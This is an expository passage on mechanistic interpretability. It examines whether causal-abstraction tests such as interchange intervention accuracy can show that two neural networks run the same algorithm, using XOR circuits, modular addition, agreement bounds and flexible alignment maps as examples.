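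The search that starts from algorithms uses IIA, so it is closer to what a researcher does with N1 and N2. Two bits give only four inputs and 16 base–source pairs, so each IIA has no sampling error, and more data wouldn't remove any candidates. The assignments used plain groups of neurons, so the ambiguity doesn't come from rotations or anything more flexible.

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four of them reached an IIA of 1. Writing the bits as $p$ and $q$, with $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", these were:

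| Formula | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|
| $(p \lor q) \land \neg(p \land q)$ | At least one; not both |
| $\neg\big((p \land q) \lor \neg(p \lor q)\big)$ | Both; neither |
| $\neg\big((p \land q) \lor \neg(p \lor q)\big) \land (p \lor q)$ | Both; neither; XOR itself; at least one |
| $\neg\big(\big((p \land q) \lor \neg(p \lor q)\big) \lor \neg(p \lor q)\big)$ | Both; neither; the opposite of XOR; neither again |

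The four formulas arguably describe only two algorithms. "Both" is "not both" with True and False exchanged, and "neither" is "at least one" with True and False exchanged. The top two formulas also use the same neurons, so they are one algorithm under two labellings. The bottom two are related in the same way. One algorithm is short, and the other is longer because it computes XOR and then checks again that at least one bit is 1. The two algorithms still differ in how many steps they attribute to the network and which neurons they involve.

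The problem gets worse as networks grow, at least at this scale. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 among networks that had any. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the ambiguity, and training to a lower error reduced it modestly. A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, likewise found that larger hidden layers lead to many more equivalent circuits, and that training methods which encourage sparsity are only weakly associated with uniqueness. Nobody can enumerate every assignment in a language model, so the extent to which these results apply to language models is unknown.

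Méloux and colleagues tested networks one at a time, but their findings also matter for comparing pairs. Suppose N1 matches two incompatible algorithms, P and Q, while N2 matches only P. A researcher who chose P as the shared causal model would conclude that the networks run the same algorithm, and one who chose Q would conclude that they don't, without either making a measurement error. The recurrent networks in the counting study were already close to this situation, since they matched both Up-Down and Up-Up under linear maps.

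Testing both networks against a list of rival models and reporting every match would help. Two XOR networks that match the same four formulas out of 56 presumably have more in common than two that have only one matching formula in common. But on a realistic task the list is never complete. Preferring the simplest algorithm doesn't seem to be enough either, since Méloux and colleagues doubt that one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

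Uniqueness doesn't seem to matter if a researcher only wants to predict how N1 and N2 respond to the interventions in A, because an exact match gives those predictions whatever else the networks match. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which posit different underlying entities and give the same predictions. This is a less convincing defence of the verdict that N1 and N2 run the same algorithm, because that verdict is about which algorithm they run, and the test hasn't singled one out.

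### Modular addition: two algorithms or one?

A dispute about modular addition stems largely from the choice of level. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $n$. Hours on a clock face work this way with $n = 12$, so 10 plus 3 is 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks learn at least two different algorithms for addition modulo $n$. Both begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/n$, where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

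The **Clock** algorithm adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The identity requires multiplying the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention.

The **Pizza** algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

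$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

$E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This needs absolute values but no multiplication of the inputs. The resulting score is, approximately,

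$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes the network's confidence depend on how far apart the inputs are. On a clock face with $k = 1$, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1.00 both times, but the Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. Several circles help because numbers opposite on one may not be opposite on another.

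Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with $n = 59$. In one, the attention was constant, so the network couldn't use it to multiply. The other had ordinary attention. Both learned the task, but they differed on several measurements:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to the two inputs (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
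| Variation in the correct answer's score that the difference $a-b$ doesn't explain (0 = none) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The constant-attention network behaves as the Pizza algorithm predicts. After Zhong and colleagues reduced it to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other, with some possible hybrids in between.

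McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks implement the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron that follows a wave of one frequency still responds to a limited set of answers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Combining a few frequencies makes one answer score higher than the rest.

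They also prove a bound on how many frequencies this takes. Suppose each frequency can add at most 1 to a score. For $n = 59$, five randomly chosen frequencies then have at least a 0.9 probability of putting the correct answer's score more than 0.5 above every other score. This is consistent with the small number of frequencies that earlier researchers had found in trained networks.

Their evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave than the first. In every architecture, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. With $n = 66$, which does have smaller factors, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as one would expect if they were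 approximating the theorem.

Most of this is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, and to that extent the disagreement is about the level of description. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" for what happens within one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for how the whole network combines its circles. Zhong and colleagues had already reported that networks run several circles in parallel. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits can compute the features, and compare this to implementing the same graph search with a queue or a linked list.

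Part of the disagreement is about the networks themselves. In McCracken and colleagues' fits, the first layer of neurons in ordinary-attention transformers is well described by a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. An ideal Clock would supply those neurons with waves in $a+b$, so this seems to be evidence that the networks are less Clock-like than Zhong and colleagues thought. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and contradict Zhong and colleagues by denying that the two designs produce distinct circuits. They group all the neurons that belong to one learned representation, study the shape that the group's activations form, and report equivalent shapes in both designs across hundreds of circuits. Even if the shapes are equivalent, the differences in the table above still need an explanation. The scores could differ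 because later weights can read the same shape in different ways.

The ordinary IIA test could easily miss the difference between Clock and Pizza. Suppose the causal model computes the sum as one variable and then reports it. If the result of the angle addition (Clock) or the midpoint (Pizza) from a run on 10 + 3 is inserted into a run on 2 + 2, idealised versions of both algorithms will answer 1, as the causal model predicts. With $n = 59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so both would match the causal model perfectly and be judged the same algorithm. They differ in their scores, 1.00 for Clock and 0.26 for Pizza, which IIA does not measure.

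To separate the two, the researcher would need a causal model that also tracks the difference $a-b$, or a test that compares scores. Whether to do this depends on the purpose of the comparison. McCracken and colleagues' coarse description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger $n$. The finer description is better for predicting whether two networks will make mistakes on the same inputs, because a Pizza network is more likely to fail on nearly opposite numbers, a weakness Clock networks don't have.

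## If two networks each roughly match the model, do they match each other?

If two networks match A exactly, they agree with each other after every intervention that A describes. If they match it only roughly, each network departs from A on some interventions, and how well the two agree depends on whether they depart on the same ones. We can't tell this from the two IIAs, but they limit how much the networks can disagree. These limits assume that both scores are for the same causal model. Different rules apply if the researcher changes the model from one pair of networks to the next, or reaches A through an intermediate model.

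### Two scores for one causal model

Of the 1,000 interventions in the invented running example, N1 failed to match A on 70 and N2 on 90. N1 and N2 agree on an intervention if they give the same output after the researcher makes the swap in each network using that network's own alignment map. Because hierarchical equality has only two answers, if both networks fail on an intervention, both give the opposite of A's answer and so agree with each other. They disagree only when exactly one of them fails.

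| How the failures overlap | Failures in common | Disagreements | Agreement between N1 and N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 160 | 84% |
| As often as chance would predict | About 6 | About 147 | About 85% |
| N2 fails wherever N1 does | 70 | 20 | 98% |

For the general case, let $a$ and $b$ be the two IIAs on the same interventions, and let $c$ be the share on which both networks agree with A. Both fail on a share $1 - a - b + c$, so with two possible answers their agreement with each other is $1 - a - b + 2c$. The smallest possible $c$ is $a + b - 1$, when the failures don't overlap (assuming that $a + b$ is at least 1). The largest is the smaller of $a$ and $b$. Therefore

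$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

Both limits also hold for tasks with more than two possible answers, such as counting. But the networks reach the upper limit only if they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If N2 failed wherever N1 did but always gave a different wrong answer, they would agree on 91% of interventions instead of 98%.

So N1 and N2 can both pass a threshold of 0.90 against A and fail the same threshold against each other. To reach 90% agreement, they would need at least 30 failures in common, about five times as many as expected by chance. The two IIAs alone guarantee 90% agreement only if they add up to at least 1.90, for example 0.95 each.

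We might expect the two networks' failures to overlap somewhat. Alpaca's IIA was lower on examples it answered wrongly, which suggests that failures concentrate where the task is hard, and the same examples may well be hard for both networks. But the failures could also be completely separate. Suppose half of the 1,000 interventions swap $Y_1$ and half swap $Y_2$, and that N1 fails only on $Y_1$ and N2 only on $Y_2$. Then N1's IIA is 0.86 for $Y_1$ and 1.00 for $Y_2$, while N2's is 1.00 and 0.82. The overall scores of 0.93 and 0.91 hide this difference, but reporting the IIA for each variable would show it without any more interventions.

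When $a = b$, the upper limit on the networks' agreement is 100%, however low the scores are. Two copies of one network, for example, always agree and have equal IIAs, even if A describes them badly. Low scores for both networks are therefore not evidence that they use different mechanisms. If both networks tend to fail on the same interventions, they may share a mechanism that a better causal model would capture.

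These limits hold only if both IIAs come from the same base–source pairs, which the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues doesn't ensure. Sampling error in the IIAs adds uncertainty. Directly counting how often the two networks agree would make the limits unnecessary.

### Chains of networks

Sometimes there is no fixed causal model in the middle, only a series of comparisons between neighbours. A researcher might compare each new version of a network with the previous version, for example. Suppose that there are eleven versions and that each agrees with the next on 95% of the same interventions. Each of the ten links can add at most 5 percentage points of disagreement, so the first and last versions are guaranteed to agree on only

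$$1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

For a task with two equally common answers, two networks that guess at random would do as well. After twenty links nothing is guaranteed.

The worst case happens when every version changes its answer on a different 5% of the interventions. If the changes fall at random instead, some later ones reverse earlier ones. With two possible answers, the ends of the ten-link chain then agree on about 67% of the interventions, still far below the 95% agreement at each link. Agreement above a threshold therefore isn't transitive, since the first network can meet the threshold with the second, and the second with the third, while the first and third fall below it.

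Comparing every network with one fixed causal model gives a much stronger guarantee. If each of the eleven versions has an IIA of 0.95 for A on the same interventions, any two of them agree on at least 90% of those interventions, because each differs from A on at most 5%. This bound stays the same as more networks are added.

### When the causal model changes between pairs

The chain loses agreement through small errors. If the researcher also changes the causal model along the way, transitivity can fail even when every match is exact. Consider three invented networks that solve hierarchical equality perfectly:

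| Network | Hidden variables | How it gets the answer |
|---|---|---|
| L | Whether $x_1 = x_2$ | Combines this with $x_3$ and $x_4$, which it reads directly from the input |
| LR | Whether $x_1 = x_2$, and whether $x_3 = x_4$ | Compares the two |
| R | Whether $x_3 = x_4$ | Combines this with $x_1$ and $x_2$, which it reads directly from the input |

L and LR both match a causal model whose only intermediate variable is $Y_1$ and which computes the answer from $Y_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$. After any swap of $Y_1$, both networks compare the source's left pair with the base's right pair, as this model predicts. LR and R both match the mirror-image model, whose only intermediate variable is $Y_2$. Each pair of neighbours therefore shares a causal model with real internal structure.

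L doesn't match the model that R matches. L's one hidden variable depends only on the left pair, so swapping it can't bring in the source's right-hand comparison. If each equality holds half the time, independently in base and source, L's IIA for $Y_2$ is 0.50. A more flexible alignment map wouldn't help, because a single true-or-false variable can only be relabelled. L and R share only the input–output model, which has no intermediate variable. They can't share a model with an informative intermediate variable, because that variable would have to depend only on the left pair to match L and only on the right pair to match R.

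This example assumes that the network's inputs are paired only with the causal model's inputs. If the researcher could also pair network inputs with intermediate variables, swapping $x_3$ and $x_4$ together would have exactly the effect that A predicts for a swap of $Y_2$. This is true of any network that solves the task, so a match at a layer that only copies the input is very weak evidence that the network implements A.

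One could also object that L and R run the same algorithm with the two pairs exchanged. That seems right if the researcher relabels the inputs, but the comparisons above used the same input labels for both networks.

LR can match both smaller models because an abstraction may leave out some of a network's variables. For example, Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network of thirteen variables has a layer of four hidden units with no counterpart in the high-level model. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter test in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems with known explanations, including gases, electronic circuits and a small transformer. Only the scores that also involved changing the ignored variables, to check that they have no effect, passed every controlled test.

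Under this rule, LR wouldn't match the model with only $Y_1$, because disturbing LR's right-hand comparison changes the answer, and this would break the link between L and LR. But Méloux and colleagues exempt variables that the researcher declares internal to a step, such as the wires inside an adding circuit. A researcher could reasonably declare LR's right-hand comparison internal to the step that computes the answer from $Y_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, and LR would then still match the model.

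The simpler remedy is to choose A in advance and test every network against it. LR then matches A, but L and R do not, because each lacks one of A's variables. L and R therefore can't be judged equivalent through a chain of pairwise comparisons.

### Abstractions stacked on one another

A researcher may also reach A in two steps, by matching a network N to a detailed causal model M and then simplifying M to A. For hierarchical equality, M could have four variables, two for each pair of objects, that work like the first-layer neurons of the hand-built network described earlier. Simplifying M to A combines the two variables for each pair into one true-or-false value. This approach is appealing because the researcher can work out how well M matches A without running N again.

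If both steps are exact, so is the combination. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, recall that earlier authors had proved this for two definitions of abstraction, and ask what happens when the steps are only approximate. To measure the error of one step, they take an intervention on the higher model, translate it into interventions on the lower model, run the lower model and translate the result back up. They then measure how far this is from what the higher model predicts, and take the largest discrepancy over all interventions. They prove that the errors at most add up:

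$$\mathrm{error}(N \to A) \;\le\; \mathrm{error}(N \to M) + \mathrm{error}(M \to A)$$

This requires a measure of discrepancy that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the discrepancy between two predictions is never greater than the sum of their discrepancies from a third. Applying the same translation to two predictions must also not increase the discrepancy between them. Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily one can tell from a sample which of two probability distributions produced it.

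Their example of an unsuitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare distributions. Two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. A first simplification removes the influence of one of them, and a second removes the influence of the other. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, so the sum does not bound the total error. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. Under this measure, the errors of the two steps can be arbitrarily small while the total error is arbitrarily large. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors of the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, within the bound of 0.42.

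The condition on translations explains a result in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. If a high-level model is an exact abstraction of a low-level one, replacing the high-level model with an approximation gives an approximate abstraction with the same tolerance, but replacing the low-level model with an approximation may not. For example, the earlier network for logical AND gives a sum of 1.88 on input (1,1), just above the threshold of 1.8. A copy in which each neuron's value is 0.05 lower closely approximates the network neuron by neuron, but its sum is 1.78, so it outputs False and no longer computes AND.

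*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) extends the additive bound to three related measures of error. It also shows that the total error can be smaller than the error of the first step, because the second step may undo that error. Its counterexamples concern a different kind of combination, in which a researcher checks separate parts of a single abstraction and assumes the whole is correct.

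One of these counterexamples has a chain of causes, such as smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. In this example, with invented probabilities, half of people smoke, smokers always have tar and non-smokers never do. The probability of cancer is 0.1, plus 0.2 if tar is present and 0.4 if the person smokes. A simpler model, in which smoking causes cancer only through tar, can still correctly represent the effect of smoking on tar. It can also correctly predict an average cancer risk of 0.5 when tar is forced to be present and 0.3 when it is forced to be absent. But even with both links correct, the model predicts a risk of 0.5 if everyone smokes, when the true risk is 0.7.

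The other counterexample has two variables that affect the same outcome. A model can correctly predict the result of setting either one alone and still be wrong when both are set at once. This can happen if a third variable adds noise when only one of them is set but adds none when both are.

### Which of these conditions do ordinary IIA experiments meet?

IIA compares single answers, which are either the same or different. This 0-or-1 discrepancy satisfies the triangle inequality, but a worst-case bound is useless for imperfect networks because one failure raises the largest discrepancy to its maximum of 1, and N1 has 70 failures. A useful bound for IIA has to use averages.

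Méloux and colleagues prove one. Their score is an average error over sampled interventions, and they show that it adds up across stacked abstractions in the same way if the interventions at the different levels match. The discrepancy in their proof is the total variation distance, which for definite answers is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. In that case the average error is the share of failures, or 1 − IIA, and the bound becomes

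$$\mathrm{IIA}(N, A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{IIA}(N, M) + \mathrm{IIA}(M, A) - 1$$

The matching condition means, roughly, that when interventions on A are translated to M and then to N, each intervention must occur at each level as often as it did in that level's own test. Otherwise, an average can hide failures on the cases that matter. Suppose M matches A exactly and a researcher tests N against M with 1,000 interventions. In 900, one of M's variables is swapped, and in the other 100, both of the left pair's variables or both of the right pair's are swapped. N fails 50 times, always on a double swap, so its IIA for M is 0.95. But a swap of $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ in A always corresponds to a double swap in M, so N's IIA for A is only 0.50.

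The matching condition can fail in less obvious ways. According to Méloux and colleagues, choosing variables and values uniformly at every level satisfies the condition, provided that each high-level value corresponds to the same number of low-level values. Hierarchical equality doesn't meet this requirement, because with three shapes there are nine possible left pairs, three equal and six unequal. Suppose a network fails on 18% of the swaps that set the left pair to equal and on no others. Its IIA for $Y_1$ is 0.94 if the researcher chooses source pairs uniformly, but 0.91 if equal and unequal pairs are balanced.

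With interchange interventions, a researcher can easily meet the condition by drawing the bases, sources and variables of A once and using the corresponding swaps to test every step. Experimenters usually fit and score each causal model separately instead. The results for Alpaca happen to respect the bound, since the left-boundary model scored 0.90 and the two-boundary model that it simplifies scored 0.86. But in the equality network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained, the model with only the left comparison scored 0.99, slightly below A's 1.00. Separate searches for a rotation can easily produce a small discrepancy like this, which the bound doesn't cover.

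If all 1,000 interventions in the running example swap only $Y_1$ or only $Y_2$, the scores of N1 and N2 also don't limit how often either network fails when the researcher swaps both variables together, each from a different source. Some experiments do include these joint swaps.

IIA also checks only the final answer, whereas Rischel and Weichwald's error covers every variable of the higher model. In one of Méloux and colleagues' tests, the real system doubles a number $x$ and adds 3. The proposed explanation triples $x$, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. The final answers are always the same, and IIA doesn't detect the mistake. If $x$ is 4, the real intermediate value is 8 and the proposed one is 12. A further abstraction that records whether the intermediate value exceeds 10 would be right about the proposed explanation but wrong about the real system.

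### Why two matches with A don't give a map from N1 to N2

The additive bounds apply to abstractions that follow one another, from N to M and from M to A. With two networks and one causal model, both abstractions end at A:

$$N_1 \;\longrightarrow\; A \;\longleftarrow\; N_2$$

Getting from N1 to N2 requires following the second arrow backwards, and an abstraction generally has no inverse. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define abstraction by maps from low-level to high-level values that reach every high-level value, and they note that many low-level interventions can typically produce the same high-level intervention. In hierarchical equality with three shapes, 36 of the 81 inputs make both pairs unequal. When N1 processes one of these inputs, A records only that $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are False. N2 may have 36 different hidden states that fit this description,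 and A provides no basis for choosing among them.

The translation into A loses information even though alignment maps must be invertible. A rotation is invertible, but it is only the first part of the translation. The second part reads a true-or-false value from several coordinates and ignores the rest.

If the two layers have the same size, a researcher could try to avoid A by applying N1's rotation and then the inverse of N2's. This maps N1's hidden states to N2's, but the two fits don't ensure that the map preserves what the states represent. N1 might store "left pair equal" as +1 on some coordinate and "unequal" as −1, while N2 does the opposite. Both networks can still have an IIA of 1.00, because each fit only moves values within one network, but the combined map would turn "equal" in N1 into "unequal" in N2.

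A standard way to map a high-level value back to low-level states is to spread probability evenly over all the states with that value. Zennaro and colleagues warn that the result may be physically meaningless. Rischel and Weichwald instead require the researcher to specify how to carry out each high-level intervention. One of their examples is total cholesterol, which combines two types, LDL and HDL. Various diets can change the total, and if they have different effects on LDL and HDL, "set total cholesterol" doesn't determine what will happen.

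IIA experiments avoid this choice by taking each network's replacement state from that network's own run on the source, so no state passes from one network to the other. The range of 84% to 98% therefore comes from two separate experiments and doesn't show that a state from N1 would work inside N2. A researcher would have to test that directly.

Treating one network as the high-level model of the other doesn't help either. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) studies how to learn the missing maps between two known causal models, but it treats one model as the base and the other as its abstraction. Two networks trained on the same task needn't be related in this way. If N2 stores the shapes in its input and N1 stores only the two comparisons, there may be a good map from N2's states to N1's, but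 a map in the other direction would have to recover the shapes from two true-or-false values.

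## Can a flexible alignment map make any two networks match?

The bounds on agreement took each network's alignment map as given, but the researcher fits it, and every swap passes through both the map and its inverse. A rotation can do little to the hidden state, but if the map can be any invertible function, it can carry out A's computation itself. A perfect IIA then no longer depends on how the network gets its answers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist under fairly mild conditions, and their experiments come close to finding them.

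### What the theorem assumes

Their Theorem 1 starts with any algorithm for a task and any network. If five assumptions hold, there is an invertible map under which the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, for all interventions that take their values from runs on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could list them one after another. Sentences and digital images qualify, but arbitrary real-valued vectors don't.
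2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state from which the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

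The second assumption is the most questionable, since a network could discard information about its input. In the hand-built equality network described earlier, the first hidden layer is zero for every equal pair, so (a,a) and (b,b) produce the same hidden state and the theorem doesn't cover the network. Trained networks seem to discard less. Sutter and colleagues found no two identical hidden states among 1,280,000 inputs to a trained equality network. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1.

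### How a map can match any algorithm

The proof constructs the map directly. For hierarchical equality, we can take one layer and assign one coordinate to $Y_1$ and another to $Y_2$, leaving a third unassigned. We then number all the inputs and map each hidden state to its input's number in every coordinate, so the hidden state for input 5 becomes (5, 5, 5). This loses no information, because each number belongs to exactly one hidden state.

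Suppose the base (a,a,b,b) is input 5 and the source (a,b,c,d) is input 12. Swapping $Y_1$ gives (12, 5, 5). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. We can tell from the numbers that the left comparison comes from input 12 and everything else from input 5, so A predicts False. We pick a hidden state from which the later layers answer False, and define the inverse of the map to send (12, 5, 5) to that state. We do the same for every other combination that a swap can produce.

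For the map to be invertible, each combination needs its own hidden state, and there are always enough states. By the third assumption, at least one state leads to False. Because the later layers are continuous, every state in a small region around it also leads to False. That region contains uncountably many states, and the inputs and swaps require only countably many.

The construction does not depend on how the network gets from input to answer. It only requires that the network have distinct states for distinct inputs and later layers that can give either answer. The inverse of the map is in effect a lookup table of A's predictions.

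The fifth assumption matters only for runs without a swap, where the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network's own answer has to be right. When the source and base differ, the map determines the output, and even a network that can't do the task can agree with A every time.

### What this does to the comparison

If N1 and N2 both meet the assumptions, then for every causal model A that solves the task and fits inside them,

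$$\max_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{IIA}_{\varphi}(N_1, A) \;=\; \max_{\varphi}\ \mathrm{IIA}_{\varphi}(N_2, A) \;=\; 1$$

where $\varphi$ ranges over all invertible maps. Both networks pass any threshold. They would also pass for any rival algorithm, so the researcher could conclude that N1 and N2 both run A, and with equal justification that they both run something else. Agreement above a threshold wasn't transitive in the earlier chains of networks. With unrestricted maps a match becomes transitive again, but only because it holds between any two networks that solve the task (and meet the other assumptions). The verdict then adds nothing to a comparison of their test accuracy.

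### Trained maps on hierarchical equality

A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. With the identity map, they searched for the best neurons for each variable, adding one neuron at a time. Their linear map was a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which also allows reflections). Their non-linear map was a reversible residual network (RevNet), whose layers each have an exact inverse. A RevNet with more or wider layers can express more complicated functions.

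The network under test had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate on the hierarchical equality task. The alignment maps were fitted on 1,280,000 interventions and tested on 10,000 new ones. The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, A's IIA was much lower in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

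A researcher who used only rotations would conclude that the network holds the two comparisons in its first layer and has merged them by its third. The RevNet's scores don't support this conclusion because they are equally high at every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented.

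Sutter and colleagues also fitted maps to versions of the network with random weights. These networks can't do the task. Guessing would score about 0.50, but the most complex RevNet map reached an IIA above 0.80 in the first layer.

The RevNets didn't match the algorithm that only stores the identity of the first object. It stayed at about 0.50 with all three kinds of map, although the theorem should apply to it too. This seems to be a limit of the RevNets. A RevNet trained on 1,280,000 interventions didn't exceed 0.55 even on its training examples, while one trained on only 1,000 reached 0.99 on them, presumably by memorising them. The trained network also makes matching hard, because in its third layer the closest hidden states with the same two equality values are about 45 times closer together than the closest states with different values. A map therefore has to magnify tiny differences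 to recover which object came first.

### Two networks trained to run different algorithms

The most relevant experiment for comparing networks is in an appendix. The task involves three equalities, $p = [x_1 = x_2]$, $q = [x_3 = x_4]$ and $r = [x_5 = x_6]$, and two algorithms give the same answer on every input:

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) \;=\; q \land (p \lor r)$$

The one on the left, "and-or-and", has $p \land q$ and $q \land r$ as its intermediate variables. The one on the right, "and-or", has $q$ and $p \lor r$. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to run each algorithm. They did this by including swaps in the training, so that the network had to give the algorithm's predicted output whenever they swapped a particular group of neurons in its second layer. They then froze each network and tested it against both algorithms. These are the results for that layer:

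| Network trained to run | Map | IIA for and-or-and | IIA for and-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | Rotation | Perfect | About 0.75 |
| And-or-and | RevNet | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-or | Rotation | About 0.65 | Perfect |
| And-or | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |

The two networks had different training targets. With rotations as alignment maps and a threshold of 0.90, a researcher who chose either algorithm as the shared causal model would find that only one network matches it. With RevNets, both networks match both algorithms, so the comparison wrongly judges them equivalent.

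### Language models that can't do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango; Kristi gave it to", the second name repeats, so the answer is the first name, Juana. If the first name repeated instead, the answer would be Kristi. Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence with the other order should change the answer from Juana to Kristi. They made this swap in the middle layer and assigned half of that layer's coordinates to the variable.

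Only the two larger models learned the task, but with RevNets, all four models reached an IIA of essentially 100% before training. The two small models could still be aligned after training, but less well. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, when their hidden states come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the information it needs.

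The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. Its IIA over the course of training depended on the map:

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| 8-layer RevNet | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| 4-layer RevNet | Mostly near-perfect, with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| 1- and 2-layer RevNets | Reaches perfect only as training advances |
| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and is close to perfect at the end |

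So a match requires a less complex map as the network learns. A plausible explanation is that an untrained model's hidden state contains the words of the sentence in scrambled form. The map then has to compute the order of the names and find a hidden state that makes the later layers produce the other name. A trained model has already computed something like the order of the names, in a form that its later layers use, so the map only has to locate it.

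The dip at step 1,000 fits this explanation. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model at that stage may rely on word frequencies and make little use of context, which would leave less information for the map to use.

### Does the map work on new inputs?

One reply is that the theorem only proves that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. A researcher who has to learn the map from limited data and test it on new inputs might never find such a map.

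They tested this on IOI. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences but could share names. When they used entirely different names for testing, they could no longer find a good map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still had a perfect IIA with a RevNet and a fairly high one with a rotation. Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure in Alpaca's random-weight counterpart when they changed the prompt.

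This reply works well for separating a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. It is less useful for comparing N1 and N2, because both have learned it. The and-or experiment already tested its maps on new inputs, since its objects were random vectors and practically none of those in the test set had appeared in training. The RevNets still matched each network to the algorithm it hadn't been trained to run. The hidden states probably contained enough information about $p$, $q$ and $r$ for a RevNet to compute the variables of either algorithm, and this works as well for new objects as for old ones.

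A larger change to the inputs, such as using objects from a range of values outside the map's training data, might separate the two algorithms. Sutter and colleagues report a test of this kind only for IOI, so we don't know whether it would here.

### Does the match predict anything?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept most of the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if the definition of implementation is lax enough. Their own definition depends on which maps are permitted, and they agree that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't think this makes the definition wrong, because even a contrived map gives the researcher full control over the network in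 the algorithm's terms. But they argue that a true claim of implementation may explain very little.

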